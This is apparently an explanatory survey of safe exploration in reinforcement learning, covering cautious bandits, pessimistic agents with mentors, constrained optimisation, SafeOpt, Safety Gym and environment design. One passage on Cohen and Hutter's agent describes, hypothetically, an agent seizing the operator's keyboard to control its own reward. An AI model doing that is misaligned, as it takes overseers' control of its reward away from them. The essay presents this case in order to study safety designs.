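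With a possible loss of M instead of 90, the probability of committing is 10/(10 + M). It falls to 1% for a loss of 990 and to 0.1% for a loss of 9,990. As the possible loss grows without limit, the probability goes to zero and the largest expected regret rises to 10, the same as for always abstaining. So if losses have no limit, minimax regret also leads the agent to do nothing. To do anything useful, the agent needs some reason to think that the loss from a particular mistake is limited.

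### Losses that grow with distance

Liaw and Plaut base such a reason on familiarity. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it sees an input, such as a sensor reading, and either follows the policy or abstains. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, which can also be arbitrarily negative. When the agent abstains, it always gets a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what reward following the policy would have given.

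The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a fully familiar one, where committing is sure to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing by mistake at distance d loses at most L × d in reward. Suppose a delivery drone learned to fly in still air, the input is the wind speed in km/h, and L is 0.1. Flying in a 20 km/h wind can then lose at most 2 units of reward, and flying in a 200 km/h wind at most 20.

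Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is sometimes necessary. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. The average can be infinite even if every distance is finite. For example, half the inputs might be at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many groups adds 1 to the average.

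In the proof, committing earns a reward of 1 − L × distance. The average distance is infinite, so the expected loss on the first step, which is L times that average minus 1, is also infinite. The result still holds if the algorithm first abstains for a fixed number of steps, or commits on the first step only with some fixed probability. It therefore covers the usual bandit algorithms, which try everything at least once. But if the average distance is finite, a first try has a finite expected loss, and the theorem gives no reason to avoid it.

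Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps every input is at distance 1,000, and L is 1. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it always gives 1 − 1,000 = −999. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option to avoid both. An agent that never commits misses a total reward of 1,000 in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad one. The agent learns nothing until it commits, so its chance of ever committing is the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 500 in one of them. The same problem arises in longer runs with more distant inputs, so regret cannot be sublinear.

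Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain in this situation, which is the maximin choice. Under minimax regret, the agent would commit on the first step with probability of about one half and continue only if the result was good. Its expected regret would be about 500 in either world, compared with 1,000 in the good world if it always abstained.

### A trusted region

The algorithm is for the cases in between, where some inputs are familiar and others are not. The agent always abstains on inputs more than ln T away from the familiar input, where T is the planned number of steps. For 500,000 steps, that distance is about 13.

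The agent divides the region inside the boundary into small cells and treats all inputs in a cell alike. For each cell it adds up the average reward so far, a margin for chance that shrinks with every try, and an allowance for differences within the cell. The agent commits if the total is zero or more, but once the total falls below zero, it never commits in that cell again. Suppose the average in a cell is −2 and the allowance is 0.1. After a few tries the margin might be 3, which gives a total of 1.1, so the agent commits again. Once the margin has shrunk to 1.5, the total is −0.4 and the agent stops committing in that cell.

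The agent explores optimistically inside the boundary, much like the upper confidence bound algorithm, and tries every cell whose inputs come up at least once. The boundary is its only precaution. This is acceptable because a mistake inside the boundary loses at most about 13 × L, which the agent can make up over half a million steps.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and n numbers describe each input, expected regret grows at most in proportion to

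T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs beyond the boundary)

The first term is the regret from learning inside the boundary, and the second is the regret from missing opportunities outside it. The boundary moves outwards as the planned run gets longer, so the share of inputs beyond it goes to zero and total regret is sublinear.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With a Cauchy distribution, in which very distant inputs are fairly common, about 4.8% of inputs are beyond the boundary in a run of 500,000 steps, and 2.3% are in a run of a trillion. The learning term is even weaker. When each input is a single number, it is about 2 per step over 500,000 steps, even with the constants left out, while an agent that always abstains cannot lose more than 1 per step. The bound gets worse with more numbers per input.

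The algorithm did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran it ten times for each setting, for up to 500,000 steps, on inputs consisting of one number. They compared it with always committing, always abstaining and a standard optimistic algorithm. The inputs came from either a normal distribution, in which distant inputs are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution.

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Standard optimistic algorithm | Cautious algorithm | Always abstain |
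|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Normal | Good | Good | Worst |
| Always 1 | Cauchy | Good | Good | Worst |
| 1 − distance | Normal | Good | Good | Regret grows steadily |
| 1 − distance | Cauchy | Very bad | Good | Regret grows steadily |

Always committing is ideal when the reward is always 1 but terrible when the reward falls with distance. The cautious algorithm was the only one that did well in all four settings, but its advantage over the standard algorithm came only from the setting where distant inputs were both dangerous and common. Liaw and Plaut found no other cautious algorithm that they could fairly compare with theirs.

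To use the algorithm, one must know in advance how fast rewards can change with distance and how noisy they are. Whether an error is irreparable in this setting also depends on the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but matters little in a run of a million, whereas an agent can't recover from a real trap however long the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying traps as well.

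### Optimism in reverse

A learner can also be cautious without a boundary by lowering its estimates for whatever it knows little about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try little-known actions to learn more about them. It therefore subtracts the uncertainty term that an optimistic algorithm would add.

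In the earlier example of the upper confidence bound, the optimist preferred an action with 10 tries to one with 100 tries and a higher average. Subtracting the uncertainty term instead of adding it reverses the choice, because the first action then scores −0.37 and the second 0.36. An action with no tries scores minus infinity, so this kind of pessimist never tries anything new.

*GAINS* (2026) uses a milder form of pessimism for robots that learn while a person watches and steps in when necessary. The robot considers several actions, estimates the range of results each could have, and takes the action whose worst results have the highest average. Suppose one action always returns 6, and another has four equally likely returns of 0, 10, 10 and 10. The second has the higher average, 7.5, but the lower half of its returns averages only 5, so the robot takes the first. This reduces the danger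 from bad results the robot has learned to expect, but its estimates may not include a hazard it has never met.

### The worst of the likeliest worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that takes unknown hazards into account. The agent starts with a large collection of world models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. To choose a plan, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of these models, and picks the plan for which this is highest.

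| | Model 1 (60%) | Model 2 (30%) | Model 3 (10%) | Worst if β is 80% | Worst if β is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

If β is 80%, the first two models are enough and the agent takes the shortcut. If β is 95%, it must also include the third model, so it keeps to the usual route.

An agent like this would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's result would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero for every plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero.

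The main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event that the agent's models can detect, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to tell the agent what the event is or that it is bad.

The proof uses a copy of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the copy never loses probability relative to the original. If β is high enough to include the copy, any plan that causes the event right away has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or calls the mentor.

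The chance that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the copy's probability relative to that of the true model. If w is 10% and c is 1%, designers who want to keep this chance below 1% have to set β to at least 99.999%. They can use a lower β if they let the mentor act alone at first, because the true model should gain probability as evidence comes in.

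The agent can do more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" with a reward of 1 and "tails" with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform people on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make at least 99% certain.

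Another of their informal arguments concerns an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward, and the agent can't tell whether the typed number or the operator's satisfaction counts. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would consider both possibilities and leave the keyboard alone, because taking it over would not satisfy the operator.

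### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, an agent design from April 2026, produces similar caution without looking for the worst case. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number that its designers choose. Once it has been getting high rewards for a while, it believes it has a lot to lose by trying something new.

Suppose L is 1,000, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.95 if it carries on as before. It thinks a novel plan will lead to a reward of −1,000 forever with probability q, and a reward of 1 otherwise. The plan's expected average reward is (1 − q) − 1,000q = 1 − 1,001q, which is more than 0.95 only if q is below about 1 in 20,000. If the agent had known that rewards can't fall below 0, it would have accepted any q below 1 in 20.

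The agent also hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or lower. If every plan has the same probability of giving a reward of −L forever, and otherwise gives a reward of 1, the agent hands over control when that probability reaches 2/(L + 1).

| L | Tries the novel plan if the danger is below | Hands over if every plan's danger is at least |
|---|---|---|
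| 0 | 5% | Never |
| 10 | 0.45% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 0.0002% |

Besides these handovers, the agent lets its mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them. Its capability theorem shows that if the agent initially gives the real world a positive probability and real rewards are never negative, its average shortfall against its best mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of time that mentors are in control.

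This can take a very long time. With the theorem's settings, and each step's reward counting for 1% less than the one before, an episode of mentor control lasts about 230 steps after the first million steps. A new episode starts on average 100 steps after the last one ends, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, they are in control about 4% of the time. The expected number of safety handovers is also finite but can be large. If L is 1,000 and the real world's initial probability is one in a thousand, the theorem allows about 690,000 handovers.

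The capability theorem compares the agent's performance with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position. An agent that had fallen into a trap could therefore satisfy it, so the design needs a separate safety theorem.

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can detect in the record of the agent's actions and observations. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs include every world that a program can simulate, with simpler worlds more probable.

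As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, these worlds include one that matches everything observed so far and turns terrible once the event happens. The simpler the event, the more probable this world is. If L is large enough, even a small probability of getting −L forever is enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain. The predicted value of causing the event is then −1 or lower, so the agent either has a better plan or has already handed over control.

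Cohen and Hutter's agent is only very likely to respect precedent, while the Golden Handcuffs theorem rules out exceptions for events that are simple enough. But L has to double for every extra bit in the event's description. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L has to be more than 10³⁰ even if C is zero. The limit on the number of safety handovers rises in proportion to L, so it would be too high to be useful.

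### Pessimistic beliefs and maximin

The Golden Handcuffs agent starts with pessimistic beliefs, but it maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. It weights a terrible world by its probability, and evidence can change its decision. If L is 1,000 and the risk of the novel plan falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the agent switches to the plan. A maximin agent would refuse the plan even at a risk of 1 in 100 billion. Harsanyi made this objection to maximin with his example of the flight to Chicago.

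Cohen and Hutter's agent does use maximin, but only among the models left after it discards the least probable ones. In the shortcut example, a model with a probability of 10% determines the choice if β is 95% and has no influence if β is 80%. A *de minimis* rule jumps in the same way at its threshold. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which learners considered only the worst possible result and their pessimism did more harm than good.

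Golden Handcuffs avoids the jump, but its designers have to choose L. Real rewards never go below zero, so no observation can show the right value. Observation can't show the right limit on harm in the residual state of a decision table either.

Uncertainty about the world does not by itself justify pessimism. Idealised agents like these consider all kinds of programs as theories of the world, and some of these programs stop making predictions. Suppose the agent's theories give a plan an 80% chance of a reward of 1 and make no prediction for the other 20%. Some researchers treat the missing 20% as a chance of death, with a reward of 0, so the plan is worth 0.8. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for this and think it just as natural to treat the missing 20% as total ignorance. The plan could then be worth anything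 from 0.8 to 1, and the agent needs a further rule to choose a value in that range. Maximin would choose 0.8, but using it requires a separate argument.

### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm ran on a laptop, but no computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it would have to calculate the agent's beliefs about every possible world. Cohen and Hutter's agent can work with a smaller collection of models, but they say it is practical only when the collection is very simple. The latter two designs might inspire methods for neural networks, but the theorems would not automatically apply to such approximations.

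All three agents also treat good and bad novelty alike. Liaw and Plaut's agent never flies beyond the boundary, so it never learns whether the drone's policy works perfectly in strong winds. Golden Handcuffs may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors have not achieved first, such as a cure that no doctor could have found. Even reaching step 1,000,000 is an event with a short description, so if L is large enough, the agent hands over control at that step although nothing else has changed.

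*The Irrational Machine* (2025) illustrates a simple version of this problem, which it calls "exploration paralysis". An agent on a grid knows one safe area, and its goal lies in the unknown area next to it. If the penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high, the agent keeps replanning and moving around inside the safe area but never leaves it. This is sensible if the unknown area contains a credible threat, but the agent behaves the same way if it doesn't.

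More adventurous mentors would help, because anything a mentor has done becomes a precedent. But this includes mistakes, so if a mentor causes a harmful event without noticing, the safety theorems no longer give assurance that the agent won't cause it again. If the mentor were the chemist of 1950, releasing CFCs would already have a precedent. The theorems would still give some assurance that the agent wouldn't be the first to exceed a simple total, such as a million tonnes, if its records included the amount. But the same would apply to harmless firsts, such as baking a million loaves of bread.

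Liaw and Plaut's agent has the most trouble with danger that looks familiar, because its caution depends entirely on a situation's distance from familiar ones. If the drone measures only the wind, ice on its wings doesn't make a situation look any less familiar, so it takes off. The assumption that rewards change gradually with distance then fails, and so does the limit on losses. The agent in CoinRun had a similar problem when its internal representation of the game left out the coin.

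The other two agents don't need a measure of distance, but they can treat an event as new only if their records distinguish it from earlier events. If nothing in the drone's records reveals the ice, taking off with icy wings looks the same as every earlier take-off.

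## Exploring inside safety constraints

Engineers who train robots usually specify what counts as harm and how much of it they will accept, then let the robot explore within those limits. They rarely rely on general caution about the unfamiliar.

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained Markov decision process as the standard way to do this. At every step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. The designers set a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

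maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward over an episode and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. A stepwise rule is stricter in one respect, because it permits an action only if that action is safe with high probability, whatever the average cost of the episode.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take two routes. Each bump against a shelf adds 1 to a harm score, killing someone adds 10,000, and the limit is 2 per trip. The stepwise rule requires every step to have at least a 99.999% chance of not killing anyone.

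| Route | Bumps | Chance of a death | Expected cost | Budget of 2 | Stepwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the shelves | 3 | None | 3 | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Across a busy aisle | 0 | 1 in 10,000, in one step | 1 | Allows it | Forbids it |

The budget permits a small chance of disaster but rules out a few scratches. Assigning a higher cost to a death would rule out this aisle, but for any finite cost C, the budget d still allows a chance of death of up to d/C. With lexical utilities, the robot would minimize the chance of a death before considering anything else, whereas a robot within its budget considers only reward.

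The stepwise rule also allows some danger at every step. These small risks add up, so a long run needs a stricter limit per step or a guarantee for the whole run. Ray and colleagues mention intermediate rules, such as a limit on the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount.

### Adjusting the fine

Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, illustrates the drawback with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

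Suppose careful driving earns a reward of 100 a day, while reckless driving earns 200 and causes one collision. With a penalty of 50 per collision, reckless driving still earns 50 more. Under a constraint, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, say one every ten days, and the training algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets it. Once the penalty passes 100, careful driving earns more. Algorithms that adjust the penalty this way are called Lagrangian methods.

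The designers no longer have to guess the right penalty. But the penalty rises only because the car keeps having collisions, so a car that meets the limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times before then.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that follows a stepwise rule from its first trial. It looks for the best setting of something, such as the strength of a medical treatment, without ever trying a setting whose result falls below a threshold. Sui and colleagues call this a "hopeless task" without assumptions, so they mainly assume that the designers know at least one safe setting and how fast the result can change from one setting to the next.

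Let ℓ(x) be a cautious lower estimate of safety at a tested setting x, L the steepest possible slope and h the threshold. SafeOpt counts another setting x′ as safe if

ℓ(x) − L × distance between x and x′ ≥ h

Suppose safety is 1 at setting 0, safety changes by at most 2 per unit of setting, and the threshold is 0. Safety can't reach 0 before setting 0.5, so everything up to 0.5 is safe to try. If safety then measures 0.8 at 0.5, it can't reach 0 before setting 0.9, so the safe set extends to 0.9.

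| Setting tested | Safety measured there | Further distance known to be safe | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.15 |

SafeOpt takes shorter steps as it gets closer to unsafe settings. If settings between 1.2 and 1.5 are unsafe, it never crosses them, even if the best setting is at 2. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its results only with the best setting that an algorithm could reach safely.

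Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. If the estimate at setting 0.5 is 0.8 give or take 0.2, the lower value of 0.6 extends the safe set only to setting 0.8. The upper value of 1.0 would extend it to setting 1.0, so setting 0.5 is worth measuring again. SafeOpt looks at the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set in this way and those that might turn out to be the best, and tests the one with the widest margin of error.

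Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting SafeOpt tries during a run is safe, and that it eventually finds one close to the best it can reach. The proof also requires a known limit on how complicated the relation between settings and results can be.

The algorithm's safety depends on the assumed slope limit. If the true limit is 4 instead of 2, safety at 0.5 could be as low as 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and the first new trial could do harm. If the designers cautiously assume a limit of 10, the first step shrinks to 0.1. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants don't use the slope limit when they decide what is safe. They rely instead on the statistical model's margin of error, which is itself based on assumptions about how quickly results change.

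*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) instead criticizes SafeOpt for enlarging the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. This wastes trials, and if SafeOpt's assumptions are slightly wrong, each wasted trial near the boundary also adds risk.

### A drone that tunes its own controller

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including film ratings and muscle responses in rats with spinal injuries. For a viewer with only one known favourite film, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the safety threshold, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm's fourth fell below it. In the rat data, the optimistic algorithm soon chose stimulation patterns below the threshold, but SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the patterns it could reach.

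*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to use the method on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. Two numbers determined how strongly the drone corrected its position and speed. The researchers allowed 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some certain to cause a crash, and started from one that was stable but performed badly. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored its performance over five seconds.

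In 30 trials, the algorithm never tried a combination below the safety threshold, and it ended with one that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary algorithm would have begun with an unstable combination, because its model's predictions were least certain there.

They dropped the slope limit, calling it one more parameter to tune, and used performance as their measure of safety because an unstable drone performs badly. This helps prevent crashes, but a controller that slowly overheated the motors might have scored well. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several separate safety measures, so engineers could add a temperature limit if they anticipated overheating.

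Each of the drone's trials started afresh, but a robot exploring a building also faces the risk that a safe step could lead to a place with no safe way back. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes methods that also check the return path, and says that exploration must pause if no available trial is safe under the current assumptions.

Random movements make this harder, since a robot near a ledge may slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) accounts for such slips. In large simulated and ground-robot tests, its algorithm reached the goal more often than a baseline and broke the safety limit much less often. Most of the remaining violations came from badly chosen parameters in the statistical model, the same weakness as a wrong slope in SafeOpt.

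### Safety Gym

Safety Gym was the first large set of environments for comparing methods that work within a budget. It has three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with dangers, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes in every episode.

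The dangers are forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. A step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and any other step has a cost of 0. Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps, because a final policy can be safe even if the agent made many unsafe contacts during training.

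The comparison covered two standard algorithms that ignore cost (PPO and TRPO), Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to stay within the cost budget at every update. The figures are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO's result is 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
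| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly kept to the budget but lost at least two thirds of the reward. With Doggo, they earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward, so they had learned little except to avoid hazards. CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment, contradicting an earlier result. Ray and colleagues attribute the excess to approximation errors.

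Even a point or car robot that stayed exactly on budget throughout its 10 million training steps would have had 250,000 unsafe steps. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a machine working next to people. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that neither store past experience nor build a model of the environment have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them, and recommend methods that have a memory or a model.

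### Race cars that learn within a budget

Several recent algorithms follow this advice. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a conservative policy that is safe but not very good. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of trying a new action and then following the conservative policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot tries the new action; otherwise it follows the conservative policy.

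Suppose the budget is 10. If the robot has used 4 and the forecast is 3, the total is 7 and it goes ahead. If it has used 6 and the forecast is 5, the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the robot can explore more freely as its model improves.

The robot does its bolder experiments inside its own learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the conservative policy would have to take over, and the robot's reward from that point is a low estimate of what that policy would earn. This encourages behaviour that is safe and better than the conservative policy.

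*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes another algorithm, SBSRL, which draws many possible models of the robot's dynamics and requires a policy to keep its expected cost below a slightly reduced budget in every one. If the reduced budget is 9, SBSRL rejects a policy with expected costs of 6, 8 and 12 in three models, even though the average is 8.7. SBSRL applies maximin only to safety and still evaluates reward with its average model.

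SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations that are uncertain enough to be informative. Exploration stops once no safe policy can do that. ActSafe, an earlier algorithm from 2025, explores for several episodes before optimizing for reward. In a simulated pendulum test, SBSRL found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe.

| Algorithm | Test | Safety while learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
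| SOOPER | Five simulated tasks, starting from policies trained under the wrong physics | Within budget on all five | As good as or better than every rival that kept to the budget |
| SOOPER | Real model race car, five runs, starting from a simulator's policy | Within budget throughout | About twice the starting policy's |
| SBSRL | Simulated pendulum and cart with pole, five runs each | Within budget throughout | Near the best possible |
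| SBSRL | Real model race car, three runs, starting from recorded drives | Within budget throughout | Better than the starting policy's |

The remote-controlled cars had to reach a goal behind tyres while receiving new commands 60 times a second. Vignola and colleagues also tried a version that applied the safety limit only to an average estimate. This version broke the limit in both simulated tasks and incurred higher safety penalties on the real car, so the protection came from considering the less likely models too.

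These results are much better than the 2019 ones, but "within budget" still refers to expected cost. In the SBSRL experiment, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so a car could touch the tyres and still count as safe. Both groups leave guarantees for individual states to future work. There were also few runs. Even if five independent runs all stay within budget, the chance that the next one exceeds it could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

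Another group of methods uses a model of the robot to apply limits to its state at every moment. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on one such method, which has already worked on a real air hockey robot. The safety layer slows learning, especially at the start. Having to learn the limits from data as well may restrict the robot's exploration further.

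### Learning what cannot be undone

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that don't know in advance which states are irreversible. A robot arm might knock a mug out of reach or drop a peg off a table, and a running robot might land on its back. In each case, the robot can't continue until a person resets the scene.

At each reset, the person also tells the robot which of its recent states were irreversible. The person only has to label a few states, because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. The robot asks about the middle state in its record, then about the middle of whichever half contains the switch from reversible to irreversible, and so on. About 17 answers are enough to label every state in a record of 100,000 steps.

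The robot uses the labels to train a classifier. The robot gives irreversible states a lower value than any other outcome, so that it learns to avoid them. It asks for a reset when the classifier predicts that it is probably stuck.

| Task | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | 80 | About 1,000 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | About 2,100 |
| Running at a set speed | About 750 | About 8,700 |

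In the mug and peg tasks, the method needed about one reset for every 25,000 steps, far fewer than the other methods that could request resets. In the running task, a comparison method that received a label for every step used 3 million labels and about as many resets as this method.

But the robot learns what is irreversible by getting stuck. In a maze with trenches, it even learned faster when it moved at random after estimating that it had fallen in, because this gave it more examples of being stuck. Getting stuck is harmless if someone can lift the robot out. The method doesn't carry over to a real trap, because it relies on a person to repair the damage after a mistake, whereas the mentor in the proofs about traps gives advice beforehand.

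Being stuck is also a poor measure of harm, since a robot can run over someone's foot without getting stuck. Ray and colleagues add that a rule against irreversible actions would exclude some that are good.

### Someone has to name the hazard

All these methods need a person to define harm. In a constrained Markov decision process, that person writes the cost function. In SafeOpt, they choose what to measure, the safety threshold and a safe starting point. Xie and colleagues' robots find irreversible states by themselves, but someone still has to decide that irreversibility matters and be able to recognise it.

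The easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so an agent could smash it in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Hitting a vase does add to the cost in the harder version. *Who Improves the Robot?* makes the general point that a cost limit is meaningful only if the cost captures the physical hazard.

A starting point that seems safe can also have an unrecognized hazard. SafeOpt could have searched for better refrigerants starting from CFCs and kept every trial within limits on toxicity and flammability, without protecting the ozone layer.

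Ray and colleagues discuss a form of this objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward and into the cost. They reply that separating the two still helps. A reward for assembling one product is little use for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good reason to write down known hazards separately, though doing so doesn't help find new ones.

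### Learned limits, human labels and simulators

Letting the agent learn the constraint from data can reduce the burden on designers. SafeOpt already does this in part by learning where the safe settings end, but it learns only how much of a known quantity is too much. To learn the limit, the agent needs a sensor for the hazard, and the first signs of danger must be mild enough to survive.

People can also label behaviour as acceptable or not, and the agent can learn a cost function from their judgements, as Ray and colleagues suggest. The labellers don't need to define acceptable behaviour or foresee every case, so they can object to a broken vase they never thought to mention. But they have to recognise harm when they see it, which they can't do if the damage will only appear in twenty years. The agent also has to generalise correctly from their examples.

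In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that labels can ever be enough for very capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good enough at maximising a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they value. This holds whether the designers write the measure in code or derive it from human choices. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the thousand or so labels in the mug task could convey no more than about a thousand bits.

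The theorem concerns the reward an agent maximises, so it doesn't directly cover a separate limit on cost. Its conditions also differ from those of most robot experiments. Marklund and colleagues assume that random behaviour is harmless and that danger comes from competence, whereas OpenAI worries that an untrained factory arm could flail and hit a worker. Limits on cost may therefore work well for a clumsy robot but fail for an agent good at finding whatever the cost leaves out.

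Engineers most often respond by training in simulation first, where a crash hurts nobody, and then continuing carefully in the real world. Wendl and colleagues trained their car this way. For their guarantee, they assume that the simulator differs from reality by no more than a known amount and that the conservative policy is safe in every world within that range. Vignola and colleagues make similar assumptions and say that without prior knowledge, safety is generally ill-defined because nobody can certify any policy as safe.

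A simulator can reveal hazards that its builders never listed, as long as they follow from physics the builders included. For example, it might show an unexpected way for a car to tip over, but it can't show how ice affects a drone's wings if it doesn't model ice. Ray and colleagues expect simulators to be least adequate where machines interact with people or very complex systems. Engineers can vary the simulated conditions to prepare a robot for real conditions they can't predict exactly, but they still have to choose what to vary and by how much.

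## Training on worst-case worlds

Engineers who train an agent in simulation can specify what may vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and let a second program pick the mazes in which the agent practises. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, pointed out that each way of picking corresponds to a rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Picking at random, which engineers call domain randomisation, corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason. Picking the mazes where the agent earns the least reward corresponds to maximin, and picking those where its regret is largest to minimax regret.

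### Two policies and three mazes

Suppose an agent can either head straight for the goal or follow the wall on its left, and one of three mazes has no path to the goal.

| | Easy maze | Hard maze | Impossible maze | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the goal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Follow the wall | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both earn 0 in the impossible maze. Without that maze, it would select following the wall, whose lowest reward would then be 7. Minimax regret selects following the wall with or without that maze. No policy can earn anything there, so both policies have a regret of 0 in it and it doesn't affect the choice.

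The difference matters even more during training. A picker that minimises reward can always reduce it to 0 by building an impossible maze. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the alternatives, so an agent that earns 0 whatever it does learns nothing. A picker that maximises regret instead puts the agent that heads straight for the goal in the hard maze, where its regret is 7. Once the agent has learned to follow walls, the picker switches to the easy maze, where the regret is now 2. Regret is positive only where some policy could do better than the agent, so the picker never chooses the impossible maze while regret is positive in another maze.

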